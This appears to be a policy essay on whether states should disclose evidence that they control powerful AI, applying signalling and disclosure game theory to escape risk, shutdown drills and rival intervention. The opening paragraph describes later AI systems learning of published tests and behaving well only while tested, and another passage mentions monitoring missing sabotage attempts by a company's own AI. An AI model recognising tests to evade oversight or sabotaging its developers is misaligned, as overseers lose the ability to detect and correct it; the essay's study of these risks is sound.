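A state should be more willing to disclose methods of controlling AI that still work when a rival knows about them. Examples are a rule that two people must approve every change to a model and a well-guarded switch that cuts the power. A hidden test that catches a misbehaving system may stop working after publication, because the report could end up in the training data of later systems, which might then recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts. The state then has to worry about countermeasures from its own AI as well as from the rival.

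However, a state that discloses a good control method may benefit if the rival copies it, because the rival's AI becomes less likely to escape. A state gets no such benefit when an enemy learns how to hide its submarines. The benefit of disclosing a control method is smaller if the method also makes AI more useful, because copying it would then help the rival catch up.

A state could also reveal that something works while hiding how. Green and Long describe how the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while feeding them false information about the technology. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, likewise recommends revealing a capability while withholding its technical data. This approach is harder to apply to control. A missile demonstrates its range by hitting a distant target, but an AI system that obeys during a demonstration may still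 disobey elsewhere, so an expert would want to know why it obeyed. Holmes adds that a completely secret weapon may perform badly because nobody has practised with it under realistic conditions. Secret control methods carry a similar risk, since outsiders cannot find the faults that insiders missed.

### Can apparent danger be useful?

A state might also hide its control to frighten a rival. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) explains how this could work. A threat to start a war that would ruin both sides is hard to believe, because no sane leader would choose to carry it out. A leader can instead create a risk that war will happen whether or not anyone chooses it. Schelling compares this to two people in a rowing boat. If one says "row, or I'll drown us both", the other won't believe it, but may start rowing if the first begins to rock the boat.

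Schelling's purest example of a "threat that leaves something to chance" is a box containing a roulette wheel that spins every day. A certain result starts a war, and the owner cannot stop the box until the enemy meets the owner's demands. The risk has to be small, because the owner shares it and the enemy needs time to comply. A 1 per cent risk each week adds up to about 10 per cent over ten weeks and 41 per cent over a year. The risk also has to be real. Schelling warns that keeping an enemy guessing about what you will decide achieves little, because the enemy may conclude that you would rather not act.

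A government could visibly reduce human oversight of a powerful AI system and offer to restore it once a rival lifted a trade embargo. The rival would have to believe that the operators might fail to prevent an accident while oversight was reduced, so proof that they could stop the system at any moment would defeat the tactic. The rival would also have to believe that the government could remove the danger once the embargo was lifted, since otherwise it would have no reason to give in.

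That impression is hard to create, and a rival that mainly fears accidents might destroy the box instead of complying, as in the two-fears model. An escaped AI would also probably do damage at home first. Brinkmanship with AI looks like a poor strategy for a state whose data centres are vulnerable, though a leader losing a war might still try it.

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists other ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would harm the threatener, including appearing irrational and binding oneself irrevocably. A state could bind itself by letting a machine decide whether to carry out the threat. The Soviet Union came close to doing so with Perimeter, a system for launching its nuclear missiles if an attack had killed its leaders.

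Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described the system from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. In a crisis, the general staff would switch it on by sending a radio station part of the codes that unlock the missiles. If the station then lost contact with the general staff and its instruments detected nuclear explosions nearby, it would generate a launch order and send it to special rockets. These would fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order directly to the missiles, which would launch without any action by local crews.

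Accounts differ on how much of the decision was left to people. In Blair's account, a small team carried out mechanical procedures and the rest was automatic. According to David Hoffman's *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, Soviet leaders had second thoughts about a fully automatic system and left the final decision to three duty officers in a bunker.

The Soviet Perimeter system could have deterred a first strike by convincing the Americans that killing the Soviet leadership would not prevent retaliation. For that, they needed to believe in just one gap in human control, which would open only after an attack. Believing that the system might also fire by mistake on an ordinary day would have given them a reason to fear it without making a first strike any less attractive.

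The Soviets kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter anyone who had not heard of it. Two people involved with the system said, in a *Wired* article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, that it was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders, who would feel less pressure to launch early in a crisis if they knew that retaliation was certain. Perimeter is therefore weak evidence that states benefit from looking out of control. A state that gave an AI system a similar job would need to convey carefully that the AI would act without its operators after an attack but never at any other time.

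Some states gain from uncertainty without staging any danger. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may or may not have advanced weapons and can refuse inspections. It faces a big power whose leader may never attack, always attack, or be an opportunist who attacks only if the small power seems unarmed. If inspections always reveal the truth, the small power tries to arm, because an opportunist would attack it if it were found defenceless. Without inspections, doubt alone may deter some opportunists, so the small power has less need for real weapons and may not try to build them. If weapons are expensive but still worth considering, even the big power can be better off not knowing whether the small power is armed.

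In this model, the big power is unsure whether the small power has the weapons. It is also unsure whether the small power's leader is "normal" or "crazy", meaning more likely to do something like share weapons with terrorists. Inspectors cannot find out which kind of leader it is. If the big power becomes convinced the leader is crazy, it is more inclined to attack an armed small power than an unarmed one. A state that cannot control its AI resembles a state with a crazy leader more than an unarmed state, since its technology could harm others even if nobody attacks it. The model therefore gives a state reason to be vague about how powerful its AI system is, but not to seem unable to control it.

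It also shows how an attempt at reassurance could backfire. Under full ambiguity, a small power that has weapons hides them, because revealing them would make the big power suspect the small power of being crazy. A government that displays a very powerful AI system to prove that the system is under control takes a similar risk. The rival may accept the evidence of power, which is easy to see, but doubt the evidence of control.

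A state with several rivals may have another reason to be vague. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country facing one adversary that would attack if the country looked weak and another that would attack if the country were becoming strong. It derives conditions under which the country's best choice is to stay ambiguous towards both. An AI developer could face a similar situation if one rival feared that the developer's AI would escape and another feared that the developer would have an obedient superintelligence.

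### Would the rival hold back in return?

Evidence of control is worth providing only if the rival responds by leaving the project alone. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, studies the equivalent problem in coercion, where a state uses threats to make another comply. A threat works only if the target believes that complying will spare it. The coercer therefore has to make both its threat and its promise not to punish a compliant target credible, but steps that strengthen the threat tend to weaken the promise. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma.

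Pauly's theory raises the question of whether the developer can believe its rival, whereas most writing on AI reassurance is about whether the rival can believe the developer. A rival that says "prove that your AI is under control, or we will sabotage it" is a coercer, and its threat implies a promise not to sabotage the AI if the developer complies. The developer has to decide whether to believe that promise. If the rival has already planted malware in the data centre's power supply, its threat is convincing, but the developer may also conclude that the sabotage will happen whatever it discloses.

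*When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's 2025 book, gives reasons why targets expect punishment even if they comply, and these readily apply to AI. The coercer may have other demands, so a rival that received proof of control might next insist that the developer slow down or stop supplying its country's armed forces. There may be several coercers, so satisfying Washington would not protect a project from Moscow. A concession may also reveal new information that invites further threats, as an honest incident report could.

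Most of Pauly's remedies are steps for the coercer to take. A rival demanding evidence of control could separate that demand from its others, restrain allies that might attack anyway, and share what it already knows about the project, so that the developer would reveal less by confirming it. The United States and Britain used the last two methods to persuade Libya to give up its nuclear programme in 2003. Eight years later, their air power helped topple Muammar Qaddafi, which may make other governments slower to accept such a bargain.

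Unlike bombing, covert sabotage of an AI system can look like an ordinary software fault, so the developer may never know whether the rival kept its promise.

Offering evidence too eagerly could also weaken the developer's bargaining position. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* notes that officials in Washington, Beijing and Moscow must worry that showing enthusiasm for arms control will lead the other side to demand concessions in unrelated disputes. A government that volunteered its AI test results could face similar demands.

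### Costs at home and in the market

A credible test report has to include failures, since nobody would believe that a powerful AI system had none. If a company disclosed that its monitoring missed one in twenty attempts at sabotage by its own AI, foreign rivals would see the figure, but so would the company's customers, investors and competitors, and perhaps a court. A government that had told voters it led the world in AI would have to explain why it could not fully control the technology.

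A state may also keep quiet to avoid revealing weaknesses to its allies. British ministers feared in 1933 that inspections would show France how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth. Officials may also invoke national security to hide their own mistakes. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet political leaders eventually concluded that their armed forces opposed missile inspections more to conceal waste and incompetence than to protect military power. An AI agency or company could do the same, and political leaders might struggle to tell whether a disclosure would be dangerous or merely embarrassing.

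Secrecy within a government makes this worse. Green and Long point out that very few American officials have a full view of the country's secret programmes, and that those who do are senior and busy. So the diplomats who draft an assurance about AI may not know the test results.

### When reassurance is worth the price

A rough rule brings these considerations together. A state gains from disclosing evidence of control if

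r(p − q)H > K

where p is the chance of an attack if it stays silent, q is the chance if the rival accepts the evidence and responds with restraint, r is the probability that the rival does so, H is the harm an attack would cause, and K is the total cost of disclosure, including any help it gives an attacker, lost bargaining power and embarrassment at home.

Suppose that disclosure could cut the chance of an attack from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, that the state would lose 500 in an attack, and that K is 25. Disclosure is then worthwhile if r is above about 0.63. A thinner report could lower K to 15, but if it cut the chance of an attack only to 5 per cent, r would still have to exceed 0.6. Removing secrets from the evidence helps much more if it leaves the persuasive part intact, as the missile sensor was designed to do.

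A state's wish to reassure a rival should therefore outweigh its reasons to keep quiet when the rival might really attack, mainly fears an accident, and can show that its restraint depends on evidence that the AI is controllable. The state must also have no plan to use the danger as leverage. Disclosure does less harm at home if the law requires every AI company to report its failures, because no single company then looks uniquely careless.

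The value of secrecy also depends on what the rival already knows. In the opening case, the rival has found the project and can estimate its size, so the government has less left to protect by keeping quiet. If the rival had noticed nothing, offering to prove that the AI was under control would reveal that there was something to attack.

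## What can a rival infer from silence or from a bare assurance?

If the government in the opening case keeps quiet, or announces that its AI is under control but offers no evidence, its rival has to decide what to infer. Economists have studied both situations for decades, usually between sellers and buyers or managers and investors. Most of their models deal with either verifiable disclosure or cheap talk, according to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*.

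### Why silence can amount to an admission

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box, while buyers know only that it holds between 0 and 100. He may reveal as little as he likes but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and hold him to a guarantee. If he promises "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If he promises nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague, and he discloses the exact number.

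Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything relevant to the purchase. Economists call this process unravelling because one type of sender after another stops benefiting from silence.

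Suppose that there are four equally likely types of state, whose chances of keeping control of their AI are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Each has evidence that proves its figure, and each wants its rival to believe that the figure is as high as possible. If every state kept quiet, the rival would assume the average, 0.6. That is an insult to the two best states, so they disclose. The rival can then work out that only the 0.5 and 0.3 states are still silent, and so on:

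| Step | States still silent | What the rival infers from silence | States that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | None |

The steps in this argument need not take any time. A state at 0.5 can foresee where the reasoning leads and disclose immediately. Grossman stresses that buyers can draw the right conclusion without previous experience with the seller. This matters for AI because no government has a record of proving control over a very powerful system.

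This result depends on conditions that are all doubtful with advanced AI. The rival must know that the state has evidence and be suitably suspicious of silence. The evidence must be easy to release and check, and every state must want to look as much in control as possible. If these conditions held, every state with better than the worst prospects of controlling its AI would hurry to prove it, and a rival could infer from a state's silence that its prospects were the worst.

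### When silence has an innocent explanation

A state may say nothing because it has run no serious tests or because its tests were inconclusive. Milgrom acknowledges that the full-disclosure result assumes the buyer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". Nobody can easily prove that they have no further evidence.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not affect their firm's earnings. One explanation in this line of work is that investors cannot tell an uninformed manager from one who is hiding something. The same doubt can stop unravelling among the four types of state. Suppose half the states of each type have no evidence. Out of every eight states, four then have no evidence, and their average chance of keeping control is 0.6. The other four, one of each type, have evidence. If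 the 0.9 and 0.7 states disclose theirs, six states are silent: the four without evidence and the two hiding poor results. Their average is (4 × 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.3) ÷ 6, or about 0.53. The 0.5 and 0.3 states would look worse if they disclosed, so they stay silent.

States that hide poor results benefit at the expense of states that are in control of their systems but cannot prove it. If a state's real chance of being in control is 0.9 but it has never tested its system properly, a rival will also estimate that chance at 0.53. Such a state has a reason to invest in tests if it expects them to go well.

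Silence protects a state more when it is more common for states to lack evidence. In this example, the 0.5 state stays silent only if at least a third of all states lack evidence. If only one in ten did, it would disclose, and the rival would infer about 0.39 from silence.

Espionage can also restore some of the pressure to disclose. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye models investors who may find out whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to find out, the worse the news has to be before the firm withholds it. Suppose the rival's spies might learn whether a silent state has test results, but not what the results are. If they discover that the 0.5 state has results, the rival will group it with the 0.3 state and put its chance at 0.4. The 0.5 state does better by disclosing once the probability of discovery exceeds one in four.

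A state could remove doubt about whether it has a result to report by announcing a test before running it. Silence afterwards would suggest a bad result. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly proposes that researchers who cannot yet publish sensitive material should put on record that it exists and why they are restricting it, then release it when the risks have fallen. A government that did this could no longer claim to have no evidence, but it could still keep the evidence secret in the meantime.

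### When disclosure is expensive

A state may also keep quiet because its evidence would help saboteurs or cause embarrassment at home. Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure has a fixed cost, firms disclose only their better news, and that the higher the cost, the better the news must be before they disclose it (summarised in Richarson 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*).

Suppose all four states now have evidence, but disclosing it harms each of them as much as a 0.15 drop in the rival's estimate would. The 0.9 state would gain from disclosing even if the rival initially put silent states at 0.6, because it would still be left with the equivalent of 0.75. Once it discloses, the rival's estimate for silent states falls to their new average of 0.5, so the 0.7 state, which would be left with 0.55, discloses too. That lowers the estimate for silent states to 0.4. The 0.5 state would be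 left with only 0.35 if it disclosed, so it stays silent alongside the 0.3 state.

The rival's initial assumption about silence affects which states disclose. If the rival assumed that silence meant 0.3, the 0.5 state would disclose, since 0.35 is better than 0.3. Only the worst state would then remain silent, so the assumption would be correct. If the 0.5 state instead expected the rival to read silence as 0.4, it would stay silent, and that reading would also be correct. A rival that wants more disclosure therefore has some reason to announce that it will treat silence harshly, although this does nothing to help a state that has no evidence.

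Lowering the cost of disclosure would work better. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* distinguishes transparency about evidence from transparency about capability, and compares AI developers with drug companies, which keep their methods of synthesis secret but publish trial protocols and data on harmful side effects. In the example, a state that could cut the cost below 0.1 by separating its test results from its technical secrets would always gain by disclosing at 0.5. More precise evidence also helps. Richarson reports Verrecchia's further finding that firms withhold less when their information is more precise, because withholding it then does them more damage.

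### When the most capable states have most to hide

Unravelling begins when the states with the most controllable AI systems disclose their evidence, because they have the most to gain by distinguishing themselves. It may never begin if those states also have the most to lose by disclosing, perhaps because their evidence would reveal how advanced their systems are or alarm a rival that mainly fears domination.

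*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a version of this problem among AI laboratories. A laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability in its AI can warn those who might defend against it. But only a laboratory advanced enough to observe the danger can obtain such evidence, so the warning also gives competitors a hint of its progress. A competitor may respond by making its next research investment sooner. In the model, this response hurts advanced laboratories most, and they withhold their reports more often.

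Ding's model concerns warnings of danger, but evidence of control could reveal progress in the same way. Suppose that the 0.9 state is also the most advanced and loses 0.35 by disclosing, while the others still lose 0.15. If the rival initially takes silence to mean 0.6, disclosure would leave both the 0.9 and 0.7 states with the equivalent of 0.55. Neither discloses, so all four states stay silent and the rival learns nothing, even though only the leading state's loss from disclosure has increased.

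In other cases, a state keeps information secret regardless of its content. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a job candidate who knows which of two tasks is worth doing. An employer who also knew would pay her less, so she prefers to reveal nothing whichever task it is, and the employer can't infer the answer from her refusal. Many governments treat everything about their military technology this way. If a government would classify the results of a shutdown drill whether it succeeded or failed, a rival should infer very little from the absence of published results. The rival could infer more if the government had regularly published good results and then stopped.

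### Do people actually distrust silence?

Even when the conditions for unravelling hold, the receiver still has to infer from silence that the sender is withholding something unfavourable. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game. Senders tended to disclose favourable information and withhold unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld. Senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and senders who expected more credulity withheld more.

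In the original four-state example, a rival that never got beyond the first step would keep taking silence to mean 0.6. The 0.5 and 0.3 states would keep quiet, and the rival would overestimate their chances of keeping control by an average of 0.2. Governments are unlikely to get the repeated feedback that could correct this mistake, since a state might lose control of a powerful AI only once. But the players in the experiment had no history of enmity. An intelligence service that habitually assumes the worst might make the opposite mistake and treat an untested system as a failed one.

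### What can a rival learn from words alone?

A government that does not want to release evidence can still say that its AI is under control. If proving this would be easy, a rival learns no more from the statement than from silence. Grossman points out that if a seller could easily guarantee a claim but does not, buyers will assume that the claim is false and treat the seller as having said nothing. If proof is impossible or impractical, the lack of a guarantee is less suspicious, and the rival has to consider why the government would want to be believed.

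Farrell and Rabin show that what a listener can learn from a bare assurance depends on the speaker's incentives. In one example, Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer must assign her to a demanding or an undemanding job. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her. They call such a claim self-signalling, because the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true. But if the demanding job pays so much better that she wants it regardless of her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

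A bare assurance about AI resembles the claim of high ability. A state that controls its AI wants its rival to believe that it does, and a state that doubts its control usually wants the same. But if an escaped AI would also devastate the state that built it, a state in serious trouble might want others to know.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed situations like this, in which the speaker and listener agree about some things and disagree about others. The speaker's private information is a point on a scale, such as the percentage chance that an AI system will escape. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the speaker divides the scale into ranges and in effect reveals only which range the true figure is in. They also found, under some further assumptions, that the best available communication helps the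 listener more when the two sides' preferences are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

Vague words can be more credible than precise ones because they make small exaggerations impossible. Suppose an employee always wants to seem slightly more able than she is. If she had to give her ability an exact score, she would inflate it a little, and if her employer subtracted a fixed amount to correct for this, she would add that amount back. But if the only options are "competent" and "outstanding", a fairly competent employee may call herself "competent", and be believed, because "outstanding" would get her a job she could not handle. A statement that an AI is "broadly under control" could be credible in the same way, if a state in serious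 danger had a reason not to make it.

A hostile rival may still refuse to listen. If the listener ignores cheap talk and the speaker, expecting this, talks nonsense, neither ever gains by changing. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd when the two sides share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. They think people start from a statement's ordinary meaning and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Between hostile governments, that question may have too many plausible answers to help the listener. Checkable evidence is harder to dismiss. Milgrom also identifies an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores everything the salesman reports, but rejects it as unreasonable because a sensible buyer would not ignore precise information known to be true.

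### Why a state might honestly admit danger

A state that is losing control of its AI might want its rivals to intervene. Suppose it would lose 100 if the AI escaped, and 30 if rivals intervened and prevented the escape, perhaps by cutting off its networks and disabling its data centres. If the state sees a 40 per cent chance of escape, pretending to be in control carries an expected loss of 40, so it admits trouble and loses 30 to the intervention instead. If it sees a 20 per cent chance, the expected loss from pretending is only 20, so it bluffs. It switches from bluffing to admitting trouble when the chance of escape reaches 30 per cent.

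"Our AI is under control" means only that the chance of escape is below 30 per cent, and "we need help" means only that it is above 30 per cent. Crawford and Sobel describe ranges of this kind. If the rival originally considered every chance from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, its average estimate was 50 per cent. An assurance lowers that average to 15 per cent, and an admission raises it to 65 per cent. If the rival wants to intervene whenever its estimate is above 40 per cent, both sides benefit from the conversation, because without it the rival would have intervened in every case.

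The harsher the expected intervention, the less an assurance is worth:

| Cost of intervention to the state | The state admits trouble when the chance of escape exceeds | Average chance of escape after an assurance | Average chance of escape after an admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15% | 7.5% | 57.5% |
| 30 | 30% | 15% | 65% |
| 60 | 60% | 30% | 80% |
| 90 | 90% | 45% | 95% |

If the state would lose 90 from an intervention, it would admit trouble only in desperate circumstances, and an assurance would lower the rival's estimate only from 50 to 45 per cent. That is still above the 40 per cent threshold for intervening, so the rival would intervene whatever the state said, and the state would have no reason to be honest. A rival that would answer any admission with a missile strike makes every assurance less believable. Offering milder responses, such as technical help or a joint shutdown,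 gives states a reason to admit trouble earlier.

When intervention would do a state great harm, its admission that it has trouble controlling its AI is more informative than an assurance, because the state would not invite intervention without a strong reason. This is the main argument for taking such warnings seriously even though nobody can check them, and they might justify a channel between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents. The argument fails if the state gains from the admission. The state could exaggerate its difficulties to obtain foreign money or technology, or to frighten its rival into pausing a similar project.

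The argument also depends on the state's need for help. If the state can fix the problem alone for less than 30, it will stay silent. Suppose the chance of escape is 40 per cent, an attempted repair costs 10, and a failed repair would leave no time to call for help. The state prefers the repair if it thinks the repair is more likely than not to work. At exactly even odds, it would expect to lose 10 on the repair and 20 from a possible escape, for a total of 30, which is also the cost of intervention. Rivals would therefore hear mostly about problems that a state doubted it could fix alone. If the state's engineers were too optimistic about a repair, rivals would hear too late or never.

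Intervention might also fail. If it had only a 50 per cent chance of preventing the escape, the state would admit trouble only if the risk were above 60 per cent, because below that the loss of 30 would outweigh the protection. A state is therefore more likely to warn a rival honestly if the rival can act usefully on the warning.

Ding reaches a related conclusion about warnings that outsiders can verify. If a laboratory benefits from a warning only by reducing the risk of an accident that would also harm it, voluntary warnings lower the expected risk, even though they may cause a competitor to speed up. This is because such a laboratory would stay silent if it expected the warning to make an accident more likely. Ding also finds that adding a narrower confidential channel to public warnings can sharply reduce how often each warning sets off a pursuit by a competitor. That remedy is less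 useful when the state that needs the warning is itself the competitor.

### Why a sincere assurance can be false

The discussion so far has assumed that the sender knows its own chances of keeping control. The seller in Grossman's example has counted the apples, but no government can list all the ways its AI might fail. Milgrom's model allows for this uncertainty, because the salesman's data are only imperfect evidence of the product's quality. Full disclosure in that model means that the buyer learns everything relevant that the salesman knows, which may be much less than the full truth. Even if ten states each proved that they had a 0.9 chance of keeping control, at least one would still be likely to lose it.

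A second example shows that a sincere assurance can still be wrong. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 states control their AI and 400 do not. Their tests pass 95 per cent of the systems that are under control, but also 60 per cent of those that are not, because many faults appear only in untested situations. If every state reports its result honestly, 570 states that control their AI and 240 that do not will say that it is under control. About 30 per cent of these assurances are false. If every state claimed control whatever its tests showed, 40 per cent would be false, so with tests this weak, honest reporting reduces the share of false assurances by only about a quarter.

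Better tests make honesty more valuable. If only 20 per cent of the uncontrolled systems passed, about 12 per cent of honest assurances would be false. But if every state claimed control whatever its test showed, 40 per cent of assurances would still be false, because the rival would learn nothing from the better tests.

Spying can help a rival judge whether an assurance is sincere. If the rival intercepts the ministry's private messages and finds officials as confident there as in public, it has good evidence that they are not lying. But it has learned much less about whether the AI is controllable, because the officials might be relying on the same flawed test as the engineers, and the rival's own experts might use that test too.

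Information can also become less accurate on its way to the official who gives the assurance. A company that fears a government shutdown has some of the same incentives to reassure its own ministry that the ministry has to reassure the rival. It may report only that its system is "within acceptable limits", and the ministry may soften this further before briefing a diplomat. Even if each person chooses words they consider defensible, the final statement could convey far more confidence than the engineers feel. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* calls for safety claims to be verified by independent reviewers or by people trying to prove them wrong, which would at least test the engineers' judgement before others repeated it.

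A government can make its assurances more accurate by claiming less. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is too vague to verify. "Our AI is under control" is closer to the doctor's boast. A government could instead say, "Operators stopped every known copy within two minutes in each of our last forty drills." That doesn't rule out a hidden copy or a failure in the next drill, but the government can know whether it is true, and a rival would know what evidence to ask for.

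## Which costly actions could show that a state controls its AI?

A government that reports forty successful shutdown drills still has to persuade its rival that the drills took place and were hard to pass. It could do so by taking a costly action that a government without control of its AI would not take.

### When a cost is informative

The economist Michael Spence set out the condition in 1973, using the example of job applicants who hope that their education will impress employers. Spence assumed that education does nothing for a worker's productivity. A degree can still be informative if studying is harder for less able people. If a degree raises lifetime pay by 50, and costs an able applicant 30 and a less able one 70, only the able applicant will study. If it cost both of them 30, both would study, and the employer would learn nothing. The types separate when

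cost to a sender with the quality < benefit of being believed < cost to a sender without it

*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) explains that a signal is credible because of what a dishonest sender would lose by sending it. An honest sender need not lose anything. If honest and dishonest senders would gain different amounts from being believed, each compares the loss from sending the signal with its own gain.

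Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make a threat or commitment believable. They can tie their hands by creating a penalty, such as anger among voters, that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through. Or they can sink costs by paying immediately, for example to mobilise troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon found it puzzling that the model's reasoning against bluffing does not seem to hold in every real case.

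Reassurance requires a different kind of action from a threat. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation. For example, a state might withdraw some of its troops from a border when there is a 60 per cent chance that its neighbour will do the same. The state loses 30 if the neighbour does not. A trustworthy state values mutual cooperation at 60, so it expects to gain 24 from withdrawing. An untrustworthy state, which would rather exploit its neighbour, values cooperation at only 15 and expects to lose 3. The neighbour can therefore tell from the withdrawal which kind of state it faces. Kydd applied the model to Mikhail Gorbachev's policies at the end of the Cold War, and Yoder and Haynes (2020) reported strong support for it from laboratory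 experiments.

Yoder nevertheless thinks reassuring another state is harder than making a credible threat. A leader who intends to fight loses nothing by promising voters to do so, but a peaceful state that disarms to reassure one neighbour may expose itself to another. The peaceful state may therefore offer only a small gesture, which an aggressive state can easily copy.

### Four kinds of cost

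Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two kinds of signal differ in two respects: when the state pays, and whether the amount depends on what it does later. Combining these gives four kinds of cost. CSET applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Effect of its later conduct | Examples for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | Large investments in test facilities; licensing and registration rules for algorithms |
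| Tied hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | Policy statements; votes in international bodies; public commitments to test models |
| Installment | Later | None | Sustained verification of AI systems; accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible | Now | It recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | More interpretable models; work on AI investment standards; alternative designs for AI-enabled systems |

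One action can involve several kinds of cost. If the United States builds a nuclear base to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost. They are expensive, but they make a war less harmful, which offsets some of the expense if the government carries out its threat to fight. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Quek counts this as a signal of the same kind, and notes that Khrushchev received the report just before writing a letter proposing a peaceful settlement.

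Quek tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults. Each read about a Country X that threatens war unless Country Z leaves a disputed territory. The threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and participants rated how likely X was to carry it out, from 0 to 6. The average ratings were:

| Kind of cost | No cost | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
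| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Only reducible costs made a threat more believable when the cost was low. Quek suggests that people may naturally expect a state to do whatever gets its money back. There is reason for caution, though, because the wording of the descriptions evidently influenced people a great deal. In the first column, where the cost is zero, all four descriptions amount to the same thing, because X pays nothing whatever it does. Yet the ratings there range from 3.11 to 4.45, a bigger difference than a high cost made for three of the four kinds. The experiment also concerned threats, and people may judge reassurances differently.

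The examples in *Decoding Intentions* show what governments could do, but Spence's condition also requires the action to cost more for a state that does not control its AI. A test facility costs roughly the same to build whether or not the country's AI systems would pass the tests. The study's three cases, on military AI, "democratic AI" and the release of language models, also show how easily other events can obscure a signal. In the language model case, Anthropic delayed releasing its Claude model until a competitor had released a similar one, which the study interprets as an installment cost that showed a willingness to avoid frantic corner-cutting. OpenAI's deliberate signals about safety were harder to interpret because the launch of ChatGPT had spurred competitors to hurry.

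### Why most costs cannot prove good intent

Patell and Guest use the same four kinds of cost to study intent. They ask whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it get its way in every sphere indefinitely. They think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible, but an adversary might attack because it feared one.

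They identify two problems for any such signal. In the power-shift problem, a cost that looks large today may be trivial to a country once AI has made it far richer and stronger. In the type-shift problem, a restrained government may not stay restrained, even under the same leaders, as domination becomes possible.

Their appendices analyse this as a game. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A chooses how costly a signal to send, and State B sees the signal and then either attacks or waits. If B attacks, each side loses c in the war. If B waits, A gains its decisive advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploiting it is worth V_D to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one, and B loses V_B, which is greater than c. If A leaves the advantage unused, both sides get zero. To illustrate the results with invented numbers, suppose c is 20, V_D is 100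 and V_B is 80.

Sunk costs can't distinguish a restrained A from an aggressive one in this game. A restrained A would pay up to 20 to avoid a war that would cost it 20. An aggressive A would pay up to 120, because it would avoid the war and also gain 100 from domination. An aggressive A would therefore pay any cost that a restrained A would. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since A owes them whether or not it exploits its advantage.

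Tied hands and reducible costs can work because they depend on what A does later. If exploiting the advantage would gain A 100 but bring a penalty of at least 100, even an aggressive A will leave it unused. Both types then send the signal, so B never learns which type it faces, but it can safely hold back. If the penalty were only 60, an aggressive A would wait, then exploit its advantage and still gain 40 after the penalty.

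The signal can reveal A's type only if two conditions hold. First, an aggressive A must consider leaving its advantage unused at least as bad as fighting a war, perhaps because it expects B to catch up. Second, the penalty must be at least V_D + c, which is 120 here. An aggressive A would then rather face a war immediately than send the signal. Patell and Guest prove that sunk costs cannot separate the types even when the first condition holds.

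In the model, tied hands and reducible costs need the same minimum penalty, so the choice between them depends on which penalty could be made large enough in practice. Tied hands usually depend on reputation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit, and other governments would have little power over a country that no longer needed them. With reducible costs, the state stakes something material instead. Patell and Guest consider these among the more promising signals, though a country might still sacrifice its stake if it stood to gain enormously.

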